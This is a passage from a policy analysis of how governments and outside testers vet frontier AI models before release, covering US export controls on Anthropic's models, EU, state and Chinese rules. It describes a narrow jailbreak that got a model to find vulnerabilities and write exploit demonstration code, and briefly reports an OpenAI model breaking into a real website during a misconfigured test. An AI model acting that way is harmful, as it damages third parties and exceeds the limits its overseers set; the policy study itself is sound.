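This definition would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before the model's release. If those partners then had the model for two weeks, the government could have had access 44 days before the public did.

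Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a full window would meet the EU code's benchmark. But 30 days is a maximum, so a three-day test would also be allowed. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

Under the order, the framework cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or government clearance. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer can't use it to demand a quick answer or an explanation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order "voluntary in form" but emphasizes how much it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period. These could put pressure on developers even without a legal duty. A company that released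 a model without review after the NSA had designated it as covered would have a hard time justifying that decision if something went wrong.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of August 1 and arranged to brief companies on August 4. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests assess how well models can carry out cyberattacks. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on Axios, adds that the framework was expected to set rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. The June order had already called for all of this, so the public learned very little new.

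Even the companies may not have known much about the framework. Tportal reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Perhaps the three had seen an outline but not the final text.

The White House said that only developers and researchers who needed the criteria and test methods would get them. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. It has much less reason to keep the procedure secret, because publishing how long a review takes, who chooses the trusted partners and whether a developer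 can contest a designation would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test.

Semafor also pointed out that if the text stayed private, a company that had missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the rules. People whom an attack might harm, such as a hospital's patients, could not find out whether the rules took them into account.

CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of September 10. Its status after that date is unclear.

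### Requests that are hard to refuse

The White House was influencing who could use new models before it had any framework. In April 2026, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and proposed adding roughly 70 more. Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. An administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg, as Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*.

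Officials had two concerns, one of which was security. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a few unauthorised people in a private online forum gained access to the model. Giving another 70 organisations access would have meant many more accounts to protect.

Some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. Officials who object for that reason are acting as rival customers, whether or not the security argument is sound. An organisation waiting for Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its software might lose its place to a government department, and it could not know whether the reason was security or computing power.

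Anthropic also had reasons to avoid another quarrel with the government. In March the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were in court. The company declined to comment on the Mythos dispute, so outsiders can't tell how much the White House's objection affected its plans.

In June, OpenAI got a request from two parts of the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science and technology policy office, to let only a small group of partners use GPT-5.6 at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

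OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month and had thought it might have to stagger the launch. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. A company can share a list with officials who have no say over it, so people who read only the announcement could have missed how much control the government had.

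Altman wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The company went along with it because it thought complying was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI also argued that the model was more useful for defence than attack. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its framework. The government published no assessment of its own, so outsiders could not judge whether the restriction was proportionate.

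No law required the 20-company limit, and the June order had expressly disclaimed any mandatory clearance, so the White House had only informal influence. But if Altman's description is right, the arrangement worked like an approval requirement, because customers got no access until the government agreed. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also seen Anthropic, a company at odds with Washington, take two models offline because of an export-control order.

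Cooperating with the government before release had not protected Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, the company had reportedly worked with the government to look for flaws in one of those models, Fable 5, and officials raised no objection when it announced the launch. Passing a voluntary review does not guarantee that the government won't intervene later.

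It can also be unclear whose agreement a company needs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for GPT-5.6 when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. A written approval requirement would at least specify who must approve a release. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, made a similar criticism of the handling of Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). He accepted that the government may recall dangerous AI models but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

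An informal request did have the advantage of letting the government respond to GPT-5.6, which was ready in June, before the framework was due in August. Without the request, officials who were worried about the model would have had to either allow the launch or use a more drastic legal power.

### Which government tests first

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

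Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior US official said Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation with access is another place the model or its discoveries could leak from. But Britain is a close ally that runs much of the same software, and UK AISI has a strong record of finding weaknesses in safeguards. Delaying its tests could leave the Americans with weaknesses it would have caught.

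Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. It also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in America and abroad, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story. Anthropic declined to discuss the request.

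OpenAI also declined to comment, and it is less clear how it responded to the request. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. On September 22, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that these were the models affected by the request and that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

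British officials played down the effect. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. The government said the institute continued to work closely with both companies and with Washington.

When the testing period is short, a rule about who tests first can decide whether the second tester can test before release at all. Suppose a developer has 15 working days between finishing a model and launching it. If US agencies use 12 of them, UK AISI has three, the same as it had for Claude Opus 4.6. If they use all 15, UK AISI can test only after the public has the model, unless the developer postpones the launch. UK AISI could then no longer help fix the model before release, even though the US government had not barred it from testing.

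Britain has little leverage over testing before release. Its tests depend on the goodwill of companies based in another country, and those companies have more to lose by offending their own government than by offending Britain's.

The request had not ended UK AISI's work with OpenAI by December. The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and published the result after the model launched in November. It is unclear whether the request still applied, or whether US agencies had tested the model first.

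### The independence of the US testing centre

CAISI used to publish its assessments of models. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing them while the administration carried out the new executive order. They also had it take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, another Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times, attributes these details to unnamed people. CAISI continued to test models internally.

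The reasons seem to have been partly about security and partly about which agencies would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted national security to count for more in testing. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. This may reflect respect for CAISI's testers, but a company might also prefer a familiar civilian agency to the NSA.

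The halt lasted longer than the 60 days the order allowed for designing the framework. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

By then the centre had been renamed CAISSI. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

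On November 8, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

The centre's leadership had also been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. According to Hindustan Times, top officials had not known about the appointment and did not want someone from a leading AI company in a post that deals with those companies. Their worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, although Burns had given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. Some officials instead attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned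 after a few months, and in November the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was still its acting director.

One argument for the new arrangement is that a detailed report on how well a model attacks certain systems could help criminals choose which model to use, especially before anyone has fixed those systems. Another is that intelligence agencies know about threats that a civilian office may not. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

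Critics worry that political staff could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Toh also thought decisions with such large public consequences should be explained in public.

Political pressure could also work in the other direction. An administration in a dispute with one developer might exaggerate a finding about that developer's model and understate one about a rival's. The reports contain no evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding in either direction. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change.

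CAISSI could keep the methods of attack secret for security reasons and still publish the name of each model it tested, the dates, the kinds of risk it examined and whether the developer had fixed the main problems. UK AISI published more detail than that about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking in November, and defenders could act on it.

The intended role of government testers is also becoming less clear. In late September, Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed an agreement that Trump called morally binding. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams, work with outside auditors and create an independent board to oversee the teams. On December 4, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the teams and auditors were due by the end of the year and that the companies wanted the board to meet by January 31, 2027. The board will judge whether the companies have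 kept to the agreement.

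## Legal powers to block, restrict or withdraw a model

Some governments can act against a model without the developer's consent. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that took two of Anthropic's models offline three days after their release. Most laws written specifically for frontier AI require developers to disclose information, but few let anyone stop a launch.

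### The order of June 12, 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours red teaming Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

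Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government attributed the finding only to a trusted partner. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon was an unusual outside tester because it was also a major investor in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power.

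David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's account of what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account as saying that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse to withdraw its main product on evidence it considered weak.

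At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and did not mention the jailbreak.

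The order left US citizens free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone. During the shutdown it changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship data, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes. If it collects that data, a similar order in future might cut off only foreigners.

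### The dispute over severity

Anthropic agreed that the jailbreak worked but not that it was dangerous. When it tested other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. The jailbreak would score close to zero on a scale that measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

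Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has published no tests to support this, and several cybersecurity experts sided with Anthropic. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check. On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument about this particular jailbreak is stronger than the government's.

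The government may still have had good reason to act. A jailbreak found within three days of launch might be the first of several, and officials may have had classified information about who was trying to use the model. But Anthropic's own results suggest the order could have only a limited effect, because the Commerce Secretary cannot withdraw a Chinese model that does the same thing.

Anthropic warned that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, it would in effect halt all new frontier releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. But the company said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

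### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, while *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) gives the number of partners as around 100. About 200 firms had used a Mythos model through Project Glasswing earlier that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Foreign partners still had no access, and Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone.

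Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary.

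Lutnick gave the terms in his letter. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for and address security risks in the models
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including for future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity

The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, DW reports.

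Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the government's testers. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and contribute computing power for their research. None of this gives the government a formal veto over Anthropic's next model, but after losing its two best models for 18 days, Anthropic is unlikely to ignore an official who asks it to delay a release.

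### Who found, who judged and who decided

| Step | Who took it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Found the jailbreak | Amazon's researchers | Informal influence |
| Judged the risk | The Commerce Department, possibly through CAISI | Advisory role, if CAISI advised before the order |
| Ordered the restriction | The Commerce Secretary | Withdrawal power |
| Switched the models off worldwide | Anthropic | Compliance, going further than the order's wording |
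| Tested the new safeguards | CAISI | Advisory role |
| Allowed the models back | The Commerce Secretary | Approval requirement, then an end to the controls |

The order was formally an approval requirement, since Anthropic could have applied for licences, but in practice it withdrew a product that people were already using. It worked within hours only because Anthropic had never published the models' weights.

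The second row of the table is the least certain. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was needed.

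On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department which red-team reports lay behind the order, who had prepared them, and whether it had held other companies' models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, and who would decide when access could return. Without those answers, nobody outside the government can tell how much an outside tester's evidence contributed to the decision.

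Amazon's report had an effect that most outside findings don't. Barton-Cooper warned xAI about a universal jailbreak in 2025 and got only an automated reply. The jailbreak Amazon reported was much narrower, so Amazon's standing probably mattered at least as much as the severity of the finding.

### The legal basis and the missing appeal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

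Applying such a letter to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might be diverted to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never used these grounds to control every foreign person's access to a product, whatever their country or purpose.

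The main legal question is whether letting someone abroad use a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

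Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one argument for the government, that foreign companies could copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this a strained basis for the order, because export rules don't treat technology as released just because someone could laboriously copy it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the argument that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions that help someone build a cyberweapon. That would support a control on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. The government's case is strongest when applied to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

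No court ruled on any of this. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, which represented Legion.

An administrative appeal would have been little help. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a bureau action has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary, who must decide within a reasonable time. The action stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it, and the Under Secretary's decision is final. The appeal would have gone to Kessler, whose superior had signed the order. The export control act also exempts most decisions from the statute under which courts usually review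 federal agencies, so a challenger can make only narrower claims, such as arguing that the department exceeded its powers.

Because of the order, a developer that declines a voluntary test under the federal framework also has to consider that a compulsory order could arrive without warning. When a committee member doubted that the next developer would volunteer, Kessler replied that BIS could restrict a model's distribution itself and that developers now knew this, according to S&P Global.

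### The EU AI Act

The EU's power is more orderly but slower. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, roughly equivalent to foundation models, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

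Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and document the results. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The act doesn't require the adversarial testers to be outsiders, so a developer could use its own staff.

The Code of Practice fills part of that gap. Independent experts drafted the code and gave it to the Commission in July 2025, and developers can sign it to show how they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty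 when it judges the risk.

The second exception could matter a good deal because there are few qualified evaluators. A developer that offers poor terms and finds no evaluator willing to accept them might try to rely on it. The Commission would have to look at how early and how seriously the developer had searched.

For testing after release, the code's signatories also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. These promises are among the few provisions that give outside testers something close to a procedural right, though signatories still choose who gets access.

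Outside evaluators remain advisers under the code. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must act, which can include delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it launches, but doesn't need the office's approval.

The Commission can step in later under Articles 91 to 93, which let it ask for documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request changes. Under Article 93, it can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

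Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open what the act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The US government and Anthropic reached a similar result in June 2026, but through private letters and after the models were offline. In the EU, the developer has a right to be heard and has two months to challenge a decision in the EU's courts. As in the US, a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

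Two outside groups have a formal way to start this process. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Companies that build products on a model can file a reasoned complaint that its developer has broken the rules. The Commission has the power to act on either but does not have to. Someone who is harmed by a model but has not built anything on it has no equivalent right to complain to the AI Office about the model itself.

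If Amazon had taken its finding to Brussels instead of Washington, it might have qualified to file a complaint about Fable 5 as a company that builds AI products. The AI Office would then have asked Anthropic for information, perhaps run its own tests, and heard the company's reply. Anthropic could have shown, before it lost any customers, that weaker models did the same thing. However, if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, attackers could have used it during the whole process.

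### California, New York and Illinois

US states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. For each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

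The report is due before or at the same time as deployment, so a developer may publish it just as the model becomes available, leaving outsiders no time to object. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must, where possible, describe the type of redaction and the reason for it.

The law does not let the state stop a release. Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the heavier duties apply. In a legislative analysis, the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". The legislature passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

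The duty to follow a published framework could still make outside testing a legal requirement. If a company writes that it won't deploy a model above some danger level without an outside test, and then deploys one without that test, it breaks the law. But the company chooses the wording. OpenAI's framework for California and the EU says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, so ignoring outsiders would not breach the framework.

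Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers only death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone exploits it doesn't qualify. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

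The law protects insiders most strongly. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks for warning the authorities about a serious danger, and those employees can ask a court for an injunction against retaliation. An outside tester working under contract is not an employee, so this part of the law would probably not protect them.

The state approach has support from people who want more evidence before they regulate further. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that companies have most of the expertise, so the law should let them design their own safeguards and give government the means to check their claims. It also calls for California to strengthen its evaluation system. Evaluation is the weak point of the state approach, since the state can read a company's summary but can't demand to test the model.

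New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, neither of which is in force yet. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor then negotiated amendments to align the act with California's law. California's law has no such ban. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and can write detailed rules. It could ask for better disclosure, but that would not amount to a power to block a model's release.

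Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Its law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from 2028 large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in a US state AI law, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had a similar requirement until negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence.

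The Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it. An annual audit may also come months after a model's launch. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). People who suffer harm can't sue under the act.

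### China's checks before public launch

China is the only one of these jurisdictions that routinely requires a check before the public gets access. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Applications go first to provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and then to its national office.

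Companies generally wait until the regulator has accepted their filing before they launch, so the filing requirement works much like an approval requirement. Regulators can also inspect a service later and require its provider to explain the training data and how the algorithm works. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

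Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content that the state forbids to discrimination and privacy violations. In one test, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm.

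This test measures average behaviour, so a chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That rate might be tolerable for clumsy remarks but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. The list of risks serves political control as well as safety, so a model can fail for answering a historical question accurately. How well a power to block releases protects the public therefore depends on the standard applied.

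The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model or use it internally without going through the process, and an order to suspend a chatbot doesn't affect downloaded copies of its model.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who may act | At what moment | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Any time; in 2026, three days after release | The department's own judgement of national security risk, which it need not publish | To the department's Under Secretary, with no automatic pause; narrow claims in court |
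| EU AI Act | European Commission | Mainly after launch | Documents, its own evaluation or one by appointed experts | Right to be heard, then the EU's courts |
| California | Attorney General, who can seek penalties only | After a violation | Missing or false disclosures, or a breach of the developer's own framework | The developer can defend itself in court |
| New York, from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | After a violation | Breach of disclosure duties and the department's rules | State courts |
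| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney General, who can seek penalties only | After a violation | Breach of the act; audits from 2028 | The developer can defend itself in court |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators | Before public launch and afterwards | Security assessment, filing documents and inspections | General administrative review and courts; the measures add no special route |

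Only the US export controls, the EU act and China's measures can keep a model from the public or remove it. The export controls can work fastest and have the weakest safeguards against a mistaken or politically motivated decision. The three state laws can only make a release more expensive or embarrassing.

Outside testers can't compel action under any of the six powers. They come closest in the EU, where members of the scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office, and a tester who isn't on the panel could try to persuade it to do so. In the US, a tester can warn officials, as Amazon did, and hope they act. An auditor in Illinois will be able to record a violation but not stop the company from deploying the model in the meantime.

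Affected people have even less legal power. Users in China can complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, and Californians can report an incident once it meets the legal definition, usually after somebody has been hurt. The June order also affected customers who lost a tool they relied on, a group that none of these laws was designed for. The rules on export appeals may have let them object as people "directly and adversely affected", but 18 days was too short to test this.

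## Arguments and proposals for giving outsiders binding authority

The argument for letting outsiders stop a release rests on three premises: developers don't bear all the harm their models can do, they profit from releases, and the people exposed to the harm have a claim to a say in the decision. All three are plausible, but it is harder to show that a veto or an approval requirement would lead to better decisions, because the outsiders who hold that power will have interests and blind spots too.

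### The premises and their strongest objections

Harm to outsiders is easy to find. When an OpenAI model broke into a real website during a misconfigured test in 2026, the site's owner had never agreed to take part. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the developer. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care. But under a fault-based rule, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, and the victims bear the loss.

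A veto over one company's model may protect nobody if a company not bound by the rule releases an equally capable one. In a September 2026 policy post, OpenAI predicted that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the frontier. That prospect is a better argument against a permanent block than against a delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Holding back a model that is very good at hacking could therefore give hospitals and software companies months to repair their systems, provided somebody tells them what to repair.

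The industry largely agrees with its critics about profit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that commercial incentives can make the risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts this and concludes that Amodei shouldn't set the pace either, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Developers do sometimes give up revenue for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a binding rule would matter most for a company unwilling to do so.

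Outsiders who take over release decisions from a company can be captured by it. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. A regulator would have to hire from those labs or rely on them. Capture can also make rules too strict for newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan, and that the largest labs would write the rules and shut others out.

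Political favouritism is another danger of binding authority. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came while the company was in court with the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the order, but the government's evidence was secret, so outsiders couldn't rule it out. An official with a lawful veto could favour a friendly company less visibly by approving its models faster. Published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and appeals to an independent reviewer would make favouritism harder.

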